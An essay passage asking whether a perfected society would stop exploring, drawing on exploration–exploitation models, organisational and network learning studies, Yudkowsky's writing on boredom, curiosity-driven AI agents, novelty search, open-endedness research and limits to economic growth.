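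The online essay *The Brittle Superintelligence* claims instead that any successful optimiser will eventually stop exploring, even over an infinite future. As its picture of the world improves, it expects less benefit from exploring, until it no longer expects exploring to be worthwhile. It then discards its spare methods and collapses when the world changes in a way it had not imagined. The essay compares this to Kodak, which invented a digital camera in 1975 but kept relying on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

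The claim holds for a discounting learner in an unchanging world, but not in general. A learner that expects change has a reason to keep exploring, as the example with resets shows. The essay's illustration also counts against the claim. It compares a certain gain of 10^50 paperclips with a 0.01 per cent chance of 10^100, and says that any reasonable discounting favours the certain gain. But the gamble yields 10^96 paperclips on average. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the certain gain would be better only if the gamble took more than 10,000 years longer to produce its paperclips.

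The essay's better argument is that nobody can assign a probability to a discovery that depends on concepts nobody has yet. A society can roughly estimate how often such surprises happen by counting past ones, even if it can't predict what the next will be. But this estimate would fall during a long quiet period. After a million uneventful years, a society might reasonably conclude that surprises were almost over and cut exploration to almost nothing, even if a large surprise was still to come.

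### Groups of learners

A society can explore with only a few of its members. If 1 per cent of them try the activity that might yield 1 for ever, the average loss from the trial falls from 0.3 to 0.003 per person, and everyone can still adopt the activity if it succeeds. The trial is then worthwhile whenever the discount factor is above about 0.02, so even an extremely impatient society should run it. Small trials greatly weaken the argument that a society should stop exploring because it loses too much by trying new things, provided that what works for a few volunteers also works for everyone.

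Groups can also avoid some of the bad luck that misleads individuals. In the example where a quarter of societies wrongly abandon the better activity, suppose ten communities each test it separately. The chance that all ten abandon it is about one in a million. If nine accept the first community's verdict, the chance is one in four. But communities that never compare results keep their own mistakes, so they need to be separate at some times and in contact at others.

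James March, an American organisation theorist, studied this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his computer model, reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. An organisation of 50 people has an official code of beliefs about these facts, and each person also has their own beliefs. In each period, people adopt some beliefs from the code, while the code moves towards the majority view among the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, although some of the shared beliefs may be false.

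March found that organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members adopted the code more slowly. People who conformed quickly lost their own correct beliefs before those beliefs could enter the code. When people conformed quickly, a moderate rate of turnover improved the code, because new members brought different beliefs. Turnover mattered more when reality kept changing. Without newcomers, the organisation's knowledge eventually got worse, because its members all agreed and had nothing left to learn from one another. A paradise in which the same people live together for ever would therefore need another source of disagreement.

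In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman looked at who can see whose ideas. They simulated 100 agents searching for a good solution to the same problem. Each solution is a string of 20 zeros and ones, and how much each digit contributes to the solution's quality depends on several of the others, so the problem has many local optima. An agent copies the best solution among its neighbours if it beats its own. Otherwise, the agent changes one digit at random and keeps the change if it helps.

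When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly, but everyone soon got stuck on the same local optimum. When agents could see only a few neighbours, good ideas spread slowly and the group did worse at first. It did better in the long run because different parts of the network had time to develop different solutions before one took over.

Experiments with people have had more mixed results. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for hidden oil, each seeing the results of some of the others. The groups with more efficient networks did better, even though the map had features that should have favoured the less efficient ones. So a society can't count on better results just by keeping its communities apart.

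The timing of contact may matter more than the amount. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of points. Group members saw each other's answers all the time, at intervals or never. Those in constant contact had better answers on average than those who worked alone, but found the best route less often. The groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures. These were short puzzles with a clear score, so they are weak evidence about whole ways of life, but a paradise could copy the arrangement by letting communities live apart for a generation and then share what they had learned.

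### What the models take for granted

The models assume that a learner can recognise a good result, but a society might be unsure what it should try to achieve. Most also start with a complete list of options and an upper limit on how good any option can be. Arumugam and colleagues give an example without that limit, in which an optimal learner never stops exploring because there is always something better to discover.

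Ways of living are also less separate than the arms of a slot machine. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, give the example of a manager who hires teams of workers. Two teams may share a member, and one worker's performance may be evidence about others with similar training, so the usual method based on the Gittins index doesn't apply. A society that tried living without money would learn something about every other arrangement without money. This could let it rule out many options after a few trials, but a misleading trial could discourage it from trying a whole family of good ones.

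The worked examples also assume that the society can return to its familiar activity whenever a trial fails. Real experiments with institutions may be harder to undo, because people forget how the old ones worked or gain an interest in keeping the new ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a failed trial of the activity that might yield 1 for ever would destroy the familiar activity too, leaving the society with nothing. The discount factor needed to justify a trial by the whole society then rises from about 0.71 to 0.79. If the chance is more than about 29 per cent, even a perfectly patient society should not try the new activity.

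## What if the society's objective itself rewards change?

A society that explores only to find something better usually has less reason to explore as it learns. But a society might also want change for its own sake. Its objective would then have to depend on more than one moment, because change is a difference between moments.

### Scoring moments and scoring histories

An objective that scores single moments scores each period only on what happens in it, then adds up the scores. If dancing scores 10 and sailing scores 9, a society with this objective should dance forever. An objective that scores whole histories can also count what came before, so that dancing scores higher for people who sailed yesterday than for people who danced.

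Suppose activity A is worth 10 after a break and 6 if the society repeats it immediately, while activity B is worth 9 and 5 in the same cases. A society that always does A gets 10 in the first period and 6 in every later one. Alternating between A and B gives 10, 9, 10, 9 and so on, an average of 9.5. No plan has a higher long-run average, because A can follow a break in at most half of the periods and every other choice is worth at most 9.

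The best plan therefore keeps changing, but it repeats in a cycle, like the farmer's rotation of wheat and beans. This works because a break restores each activity's full value. If activities needed longer breaks, the society would need more activities, but still a limited number. If it did one activity a day and each took a thousand years to recover, about 365,000 equally good activities would be enough for ever.

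The cycle disappears if the loss is permanent. Suppose every activity is worth 10 the first time, each repetition halves its worth for good, and new activities never run out. Repeating anything gives at most 5, so the best plan is to do something new in every period, and it never repeats. The new activities don't even have to be very good. However often people return to a favourite worth 10, it yields only 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 in total. If every other activity were worth 4 the first time, the society should enjoy the favourite twice and then do something new every day, because a third go at the favourite would be worth only 2.5. (Whether the supply of new activities could really be endless is a separate question.)

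Scoring histories doesn't always favour change, though, because some activities get better with practice. Suppose playing the violin is worth 4 on the first day and improves by 1 a day until it reaches 12 and stays there, while a new activity is always worth 10. After 18 days, the violinist and someone who tries a new activity every day have each scored 180, and from then on the violinist gains 2 more per day than the other. A patient society with this objective would practise the violin for ever.

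Including the past in the description of the present can also turn a score for histories into a score for moments. If the society doing A and B describes each day by what it does and what it did the day before, each day's score depends only on that day's description. The best policy is then a fixed rule of doing whatever it didn't do the day before. If each repetition halves an activity's worth, the description has to include how many times people have done each activity, so it gets longer with each new activity and the society never returns to an earlier state.

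### Novelty as a terminal value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that people already want novelty for its own sake. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and thought that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's value.

He describes boredom as selective. People don't want to get bored with breathing, or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But they would hate to play one level of Super Mario Bros. for ever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. He thinks an activity becomes boring when it stops teaching us anything. Breathing doesn't teach us anything either, so he makes exceptions for very low-level and very high-level things. The low-level ones, such as breathing and cell division, have few possible variations and support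 everything else we do. The high-level ones, such as thinking, learning from evidence and caring about sentient minds, stay the same but leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and lives. In his view, people should look for novelty at the levels in between, where there is something to learn that their earlier insights don't cover.

An imaginary chess program shows why the high-level exception matters. The program is conscious and enjoys every game because the opponents and positions keep changing. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code, sees that it has always used the same routines to evaluate positions and sort moves, and concludes that it has only ever done one thing. Yudkowsky had a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would do the same to him, but he didn't expect it to. He added that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably choose not to be bored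 by its own basic workings.

Yudkowsky denied that every intelligent agent would share this taste for novelty. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would search hard for better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As the improvements got smaller, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, using the most efficient method it had found.

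Boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, but Yudkowsky thinks that we now value exploration for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. He calls a "steady trickle" of mid-level novelty a terminal value, and accepts that it isn't the most efficient way to find good options. Aliens without this value might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had discovered. Aliens who got bored much more easily than we do would seem chaotic to us because they would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

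In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He thought many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex, and that they want a new car or a promotion as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought their lives looked repetitive only because Hanson was viewing them from a distance.

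This reply suggests that most people want variety, but it doesn't show that they want to learn. Someone could get variety by eating curry on Mondays and pasta on Tuesdays for a million years, without learning anything. Another reader observed that strawberries eaten every six months may not be as good as the first ones, but needn't keep getting worse. If most pleasures recover like this, Hanson's contented people could stay content by repeating a long enough cycle of them. People also seem to differ in how much novelty they need. One commenter contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart with those who must have each new Final Fantasy, and asked how the two groups should share resources if the second group's fun took more and more energy. A paradise could include both groups and be repetitive for only some of its inhabitants.

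A mathematician later objected to Yudkowsky's view of ideal optimisers. Fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with a few very long ones. The mathematician called this the optimal way to search. They argued that human boredom approximates the best search algorithm, so a superintelligent machine would have a better form of boredom. A paperclip maximiser might also meet undecidable problems, which no single procedure can settle, so it would never run out of interesting mathematics.

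Another participant replied that perfect play is usually dull. Computers have solved some chess endings, and the best moves look arbitrary, with none of the ideas that make chess interesting to people. Weak players have few coherent strategies and stronger players have many, but the number shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Undecidable problems might not help either, because a machine could avoid the hard cases or never come across them.

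The mathematician is right that good searchers sometimes leave a place where they are still finding targets, although Lévy flights are optimal only under certain assumptions about where the targets are. But a paperclip maximiser, like the ideal learners, would search only while searching served its goal. If it became certain that one method was best, it would use that method for ever, whereas people with Yudkowsky's terminal value would still want something new.

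### Novelty that is too easy to get

An objective that rewards novelty needs a definition of novelty, and some definitions are easy to satisfy with things nobody would value. AI researchers discovered this when they tried to build curious machines. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, an agent learns to predict what will happen after each of its actions, and receives a reward for being wrong. If p is the probability that it gave to what actually happened, the reward is

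−log p

which is large for surprising events and zero for certain ones. The agent should therefore look for situations it doesn't yet understand.

Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without rewarding them for the score. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, one version still scored higher than an agent acting at random. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became long enough to break the software running the game.

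However, a curious agent can get stuck watching a television that changes channels at random, which is called the noisy TV problem. A truly random event stays unpredictable even to an agent that understands the world perfectly. A remote control that picks one of 1,000 channels at random produces about 10 bits of surprise with every press, however many times the agent presses it. To demonstrate the problem, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television made them learn much more slowly, although some still succeeded after long enough training.

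Researchers tried to avoid the problem by making agents ignore things they couldn't influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that giving the agent a remote control defeats this solution, because the agent's own action then causes the noise. A later method, random network distillation, rewards an agent for seeing unfamiliar images, whether or not it could have predicted them. A television that flips between a few pictures soon stops rewarding the agent, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that one with an infinite supply of new pictures could hold its attention forever.

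The problem persists in recent tests. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent using random network distillation, which rewards novelty, with one trained to reach a goal. The novelty-rewarded agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. It still reached the goal fairly often, though adding the television reduced its success rate by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

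The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a different solution in 1991, which was to reward programs for improving their predictions. His curious programs of 1990 had been rewarded for their prediction errors, on the assumption that they would learn wherever they made mistakes. Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that something is interesting while we are finding shorter ways to describe it. Suppose someone needs 1,000 bits to record a melody, then notices that the second half repeats the first in another key and needs only 600. The reward is the 400 bits saved. A description of random noise can't be shortened, and a completely dark room takes almost no bits to describe in the first place, so neither gives any reward.

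The best thing to learn from next is therefore something partly familiar. Schmidhuber gives the example of choosing a song. Someone who has just heard a song ten times in a row has little left to learn from it, while a very strange one may seem like noise. A good choice surprises the listener but is familiar enough for them to start hearing the pattern. What counts as noise depends on the listener. Schmidhuber notes that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who haven't.

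This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that novelty must contain something learnable, and it gives a reason why activities might permanently lose their worth. Nobody can save more than 1,000 bits on a melody that took 1,000 bits to record, so its total reward is limited, like the total of 20 from a favourite activity. A society that wanted learning progress would have to keep finding new things to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this approach for artificial agents. It depends on distinguishing uncertainty due to ignorance, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty due to randomness, which it can't.

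If a society counts only gains, people can still accumulate learning progress without learning anything new. They could forget the melody every night and gain 400 bits by relearning it the next day. Counting forgetting as a loss would prevent this, because the gain and the loss would cancel. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests a similar rule for curious agents. An agent gains reward when it turns to the television and its prediction error rises, gains nothing more by continuing to watch, and loses the reward when it looks away and the error falls.

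A society could also make trivial things to learn. It might invent a new card game every morning, master it by evening and drop it. Everyone would make real progress, and the games need never repeat, but the society would count a new card game as the same sort of achievement as a new science.

### Searching for novelty alone

In some problems, a search for novelty also finds useful things that a direct search misses. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this by evolving the artificial neural networks that controlled a simulated robot in a maze. A conventional evolutionary search kept the robots that finished closest to the goal and produced variations of them. The alternative, which Lehman and Stanley called novelty search, kept the robots that finished somewhere unusual. Its score for a robot x was the average distance between x and the k most similar robots seen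 so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th most similar robot. Distance here measured how far apart the robots finished in the maze, and the score took no account of where the goal was.

On a fairly difficult maze, both methods found a solution in all 40 attempts, but the goal-directed search needed 56,334 trials on average and novelty search 18,274. On a harder maze, the goal-directed search succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts, slightly worse than choosing robots at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39. The maze contained dead ends close to the goal, so the goal-directed search got stuck at local optima. Novelty search gave robots little reward for reaching a dead end that other robots had already reached.

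Novelty search also helped two-legged robots learn to walk. The goal-directed search kept the robots that travelled furthest in 15 seconds, which at first were often those that gained the most distance by falling over. Novelty search rewarded robots for moving in a new way, even if they fell. Over 50 attempts, the robots it produced walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the goal-directed search. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the goal-directed search.

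These results depended on walls and gravity, which limited the new ways a robot could behave. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 attempts, not significantly better than goal-directed search, which solved it in 2 of 100. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and suggested using novelty to find promising solutions and a conventional objective to refine them.

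The search after the robot reaches the goal matters more to a society that wants novelty for its own sake. It can continue for ever, producing robots that finish in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admitted that people would find this underwhelming, and left the difference between complexity and interesting complexity for later research. They also proposed searching for novelty only among options that meet a minimum standard, just as living things can differ enormously but must all reproduce. A society could similarly require that everyone be safe and healthy, and look for new ways of living within that limit.

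### Research on open-ended systems

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new things without settling down. Such systems are hard to build. Lehman and Stanley describe Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s in which small programs competed to copy themselves. Parasites evolved, and then programs that resisted them, but Tierra and similar worlds all eventually produced little that was new.

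There is still no agreed definition of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines it by what an observer finds both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise fails this test, because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next picture. The definition allows observers to disagree about whether a system is open-ended, and it doesn't prevent a system from being its own observer. A society could therefore be open-ended to its inhabitants but look repetitive to a visitor who is better at prediction.

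Some later proposals require more than learnable novelty. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) requires that a learner can keep acquiring information useful for improving its performance. The society with a new card game every day would not meet this requirement unless the games helped people get better at something else. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026), a discovery is interesting if it expands what an agent can build by combining what it already knows. The invention of writing would count for a great deal on this measure because it made so many other things possible, while most card games would count for very little.

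A learner also has to decide where to look before it knows what it will find. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that measures such as Schmidhuber's mostly describe past learning, and instead treats interestingness as a prediction of future progress. It finds that the best predictor is how long progress has been stalled. The paper describes learning as the well-understood half of the problem and says that the other half, producing new material that leads to continued progress, is still unsolved.

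Several experiments have used AI models to supply that material. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a model that processes both images and text to suggest new targets for simulated life forms. A separate measure gave each image in a simulation a higher score the less it resembled all the earlier ones. The score rose by an average of 0.009, give or take 0.004, between the first simulation and the last. One version gave the model only the most recent target, which produced more novelty but could make it harder to build coherent, linked stages of evolution. A society that wanted every generation to differ as much as possible from the last might have a similar problem, because traditions last only if later generations continue them.

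In other experiments, the agents choose what to do. *TerraLingua* (2026) put AI agents in a shared world without predefined objectives and let them leave texts for one another. Because the texts could express almost anything, the agents could invent their own structures and conventions. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreated Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. In the original, people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and building on one another's creations. The paper examined which features, such as a memory of past choices or the presence of more than one agent, help produce meaningful diversity. It also describes creating a credibly open-ended artificial system as an unsolved problem.

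The failures so far are only weak evidence that a perfected society would run out of new things to do, because these systems are much smaller and simpler than a society. But they show that removing a fixed goal or adding a reward for novelty isn't enough to guarantee that worthwhile change continues forever.

### Is a society that always seeks novelty still static?

A society that always maximises novelty is still static in its terminal values. Its art, laws and technology could become unrecognisable every century while its objective stayed the same. Its policy could stay the same too, if that policy were "do whatever you didn't do yesterday".

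A society that changed its objective could still be called static. If it adopted new terminal values every hundred years, its rule about when to change them would stay the same. If it changed that rule too, someone could look for a further rule behind the changes, or, if there was none, say that the society was always unpredictable. Almost any process has some description under which it stays the same, so finding one doesn't show that a society is static in a way anyone should mind.

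*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a classification by Banzhaf and colleagues that sorts changes by depth. Variation is change that an existing model of a system allows, such as a new game of chess. Innovation changes the model, as adding a new piece would. The deepest kind changes the language in which people write their models, so that they can describe games nobody could have described before. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing the two deeper kinds. A society could do that in its games, arts and sciences without changing its terminal values.

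*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence can't consist of optimisation within a fixed set of concepts, because it must recognise when those concepts are inadequate and produce better ones. A society's concepts can change in this way while its objective stays fixed, so the argument doesn't show that a fixed objective prevents real change. For example, a society with the fixed objective "learn things that we can't yet describe" could pursue it only by developing new concepts.

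The danger is greater if the society fixes a precise measure of novelty. Lehman and Stanley scored the novelty of their maze robots only by where they finished, so new behaviour along the way didn't count unless it changed the endpoint. A society that measured novelty by counting new songs might likewise overlook inventions that weren't songs. It would need to revise its measure as it discovered new ways for things to differ, while keeping the broader aim the measure was meant to serve.

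Whether fixed values matter also depends on why someone objects to a static society. Someone who objects to repetition needn't mind a permanent love of novelty any more than a permanent habit of thinking, which is the point of Yudkowsky's exception for high-level things. But if the concern is that a society should be able to find out that its values are wrong, a permanent commitment to novelty is as bad as a permanent commitment to repeating one perfect day. Suppose people lived best when they spent centuries with the same few friends. A society that cared only about novelty could discover this and still keep separating them, because their happiness would not count in its objective.

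## Will there always be something new and better to find?

If every way of life could be improved on, no society would ever reach a best one. Whether a society should keep looking for improvements would then depend on how much it is likely to gain and what it would have to give up to search.

Suppose each trial costs 0.5 and turns up a way of life whose worth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The society can enjoy the best one it has found in every period from then on. Its discount factor is 0.99, so an improvement of 1 per period is worth 100 in total. If the best so far is worth b, a trial beats it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does. Another trial is therefore worthwhile as long as

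100(1 − b)²/2 > 0.5

which means until b reaches 0.9. One trial in ten turns up something better than that, so the search takes ten trials on average. If trials cost only 0.005, the threshold would be 0.99 and the search would take about 100 trials. It would still end.

Now suppose that each trial instead improves life by an expected 1 per cent of its current worth. The expected gain is 100 × 0.01b, or b, so a trial that costs 0.5 is worthwhile whenever b is above 0.5. The gain grows as life gets better, so the society never has a reason to stop unless the cost of trials grows faster. If b starts at 1 and the cost rises by 2 per cent with each trial, the search ends after about 70 trials, when life is about twice as good as at the start.

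A society may have reason to stop searching even if there is no upper limit on how good life can get. Suppose the first trial adds 1 to the worth of life, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The total grows without limit, but the 200th trial adds only 1/200, which we can suppose is no more than the society gives up to run it. The society should stop there, with a life worth about 5.9, although another 12,000 or so trials would take it past 10.

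Endless improvement is worth pursuing only if each discovery is worth at least as much as the resources used to make it. A society that wants novelty for its own sake has an easier task, since its discoveries only have to be new, but it still needs enough resources to make them.

### An endless supply of problems

The reader of *Utopic Nightmares* who recommended mathematics as a way out of repetition based his case on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from those axioms. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but other true statements still won't follow from the enlarged set, so the work of finding axioms and exploring their consequences never ends.

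He also mentioned the busy beaver numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules for each of its internal states. The Nth busy beaver number is the most steps that a machine with N states can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. The first four numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870. The sixth has too many digits to write down.

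No single procedure can calculate all the busy beaver numbers. A machine with N states that is still running after the Nth busy beaver number of steps will run for ever, so a procedure that calculated all the numbers could be used to tell whether any given machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every machine. Any one set of axioms can also establish only finitely many of the numbers, so people who wanted to know more would keep needing new ideas.

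The same reader thought that dance, music and poetry were probably just as inexhaustible, but the theorem doesn't show this. There are infinitely many statements about numbers because a statement can be any length, whereas a human ear can distinguish only a finite, though enormous, number of five-minute melodies.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) also used the busy beaver numbers to suggest that each new record-breaking machine might do something interesting that can't be reduced to what earlier machines did, though he said the example was not conclusive. One commenter couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was better than making yet another table leg. Another compared an eternity of proving useless theorems to Sisyphus endlessly pushing his boulder up a hill.

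Multiplication alone provides infinitely many truths, such as Yudkowsky's example of a dull one, that 845 times 109 is 92,105. These truths are dull because one method solves them all, but truths that no method can settle can be dull too. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number called Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program will halt. Each of its binary digits is a definite fact, and any one set of axioms can establish only finitely many of them. But the digits have no more pattern than coin tosses, so, as with the noisy TV, learning a thousand of them gives no insight into the next.

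Incompleteness therefore guarantees that there will always be truths left to find and that no one method will find them all, but not that the remaining truths will be worth finding. That depends on how many of them have a pattern that someone could learn but nobody has learned yet, and no theorem determines that number.

A large population might also use up interesting problems quickly. The commenter who mentioned table legs expected people to one day copy insights directly between minds. A discovery would then be new only if nobody had made it before, and working it out again the slow way would feel like pretending. If ten billion people each wanted to make one original discovery a year, they would need ten billion good problems a year. If they were happy to rediscover things for themselves, they could all work on the same few problems.

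### How fast could life keep improving?

*Complex Novelty* begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can change what interests him. Peer has spent 67 years studying the brain, written more than 300 comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he makes table legs, and has 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky found this horrifying, because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing that he hadn't learned from the others. (A commenter pointed out that Peer needn't have run out of better things to do, since a program picks his hobbies at random.)

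Yudkowsky asked how many worthwhile problems there are for a mind of a given ability. He called these problems its "Fun Space" and said that they lie between the trivial and the impossible. Learning uses up these problems. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can act as a single tool, or that some positions are impossible to reach. A larger cube is harder but leaves fewer such ideas to discover. Smarter minds learn faster, so they use up the problems sooner.

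On the other hand, cleverer minds have a larger supply of interesting problems. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the ideas in a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand them. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that were impossible become merely difficult. Yudkowsky noted that the number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows like 2^N. Even if the number of worthwhile ones grew only like N², there would be far more than a growing mind could use. For example, a mind that grew by one unit and solved one problem every day would have solved a thousandth of the available problems at size 1,000, and only a millionth at size 1,000,000.

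This argument assumes that larger minds can understand things that smaller ones never could. Yudkowsky thought so, and doubted that there was any maximum. He attributed to Egan the opposing view, that humans can understand anything that can be understood. If that view is right, larger minds would work through much the same supply of ideas as we would, only faster.

In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky asked how quickly life would have to improve for people to feel the improvement. People get used to good fortune. Early studies found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than average a few years or even months after winning. People also tend to notice proportional changes rather than absolute ones, so they might want life to get better by a fixed percentage every year.

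One calculation of how long lives could keep improving assumes that people want an improvement of 2 per cent a year and that the value of a life grows with the cube of brain size. Brains would then have to get ten times larger about every 350 years. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so growth would end within about 28,000 years. That figure allows for 80 tenfold increases, as if the brain started out as a single atom. A human brain already has roughly 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years.

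If people were content with the same improvement every year, their lives could keep getting better for much longer, perhaps until the end of the universe. But each improvement would be a smaller proportion of what they already had. Someone whose life is worth 50 and gains 1 a year improves it by 2 per cent in the first year, but by less than 0.1 per cent a year after a millennium. If people noticed only proportional changes, such a life would eventually seem to stand still, even though it was still improving.

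Yudkowsky also considered whether digital minds could avoid these limits by storing their pleasure as a number. An ordinary 64-bit format can represent values up to about 10^308, enough for nearly 7,500 years of growth at 10 per cent a year, and larger formats could go further. But writing a larger number in someone's memory probably wouldn't make them any happier, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to know that it would.

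He raised a similar doubt about a memory card listing the first 10,000 busy beaver machines. The list would easily fit, and a mathematician might value it more than the rest of the observable universe. But the machines take so long to run that nobody could use or enjoy much of that knowledge without unlimited computing power.

### New worlds to explore

In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2015) argued that discoveries people can make without travelling, such as those in mathematics, aren't enough to keep a society from stagnating. He was responding to Francis Fukuyama's idea of the "end of history". Fukuyama feared that if political competition ended, art and philosophy would end with it, and people would be left looking after "the museum of human history". Crawford wanted a civilisation that was peaceful but still dynamic, and thought exploring space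 was perhaps the only way to get one.

Crawford's argument relies on the philosopher John Locke's claim that all our ideas come from what we perceive and from reflecting on it. He concluded that people can't imagine anything genuinely new and have to discover it. He combined this with Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows, in which people create theories and works of art, which raise new problems, which prompt people to create more. Crawford thought this process would eventually stop without a steady supply of new observations.

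Other planetary systems would supply new things to discover. Telescopes near Earth may never show whether some distant planets have life, because we wouldn't know enough about their geology to tell which gases came from living things. Spacecraft would have to visit them to find out. Settling other worlds would also raise moral and political questions, such as whether people may colonise a planet where life might evolve later, or whether any government could hold together across such distances. Separate settlements could try different ways of life, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments of living". Crawford thought that even a civilisation spread across the Solar System would eventually stagnate, and that only travel to the stars could prevent this permanently.

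The claim about imagination seems too strong. The busy beaver numbers show that people with no new observations could still face mathematical problems that need new ideas. Crawford could reply that a future of pure mathematics would be narrow, and new observations would clearly help with most other kinds of discovery.

But exploration can have diminishing returns too. The first planet found with life would transform biology, but the billionth might teach us little. The number of planets is also limited. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars and a society studied one new system every day, it would finish in about 270 million years. Crawford's description of space as "effectively infinite" may be fair for the next few million years, but it doesn't support the word "permanently".

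### Harder ideas and finite matter

There is some evidence that discoveries are already getting harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years (discussed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*). At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

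A population of constant size couldn't keep doubling its number of researchers every 13 years for long. If one person in 1,000 were a researcher today, everyone would be one after ten doublings, or 130 years. Machines that could do research would postpone the problem, but a society that started with a single researcher and kept doubling at this rate would have one for every atom in the galaxy after about 3,000 years.

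Jason Crawford is more optimistic in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. He expects innovation to slow down in some areas but thinks people will keep discovering new areas, as they have in the past. New fields could start with plenty of easy discoveries. However, Bloom and colleagues' figure is for the whole American economy, so it already includes the effect of any new fields that appeared during the period they studied. It also measures ideas by their contribution to economic growth. A beautiful theorem or a new kind of music may add nothing to income per person, so the figure is little evidence of whether those are getting harder to find.

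Robin Hanson thinks physics will stop economic growth in any case. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) argued that today's growth rates can't continue for another ten thousand years. At 4 per cent a year, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10^170 in that time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his estimate that our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy 10^100 times the size of today's. At the same rate, the economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom in about 4,100 years. According to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson also expects substantial useful innovation to end "soon", by which he means on a scale of billions of years.

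This doesn't strictly follow from the number of atoms. A great novel needs no more ink than a bad one of the same length, so people can create value by rearranging matter without adding to it. Even if each of the 10^70 atoms could be in only two states, there would be 2^(10^70) possible arrangements, which is vastly more than 10^170. According to a comment on the online essay *This Can't Go On*, the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in reply to Hanson in 2009. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, but we can't infer from this how much value the best of them contains.

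Hanson doubted that even virtual reality could make life good enough to sustain such growth. If a life could be 10^100 times as good as ours, someone maximising expected value should give up an ordinary good life for a 1 in 10^99 chance of it. Hardly anybody would accept that gamble, which suggests that people don't believe lives can differ so much in value. But they might be bad at imagining a life that good, or reluctant to gamble their lives for it.

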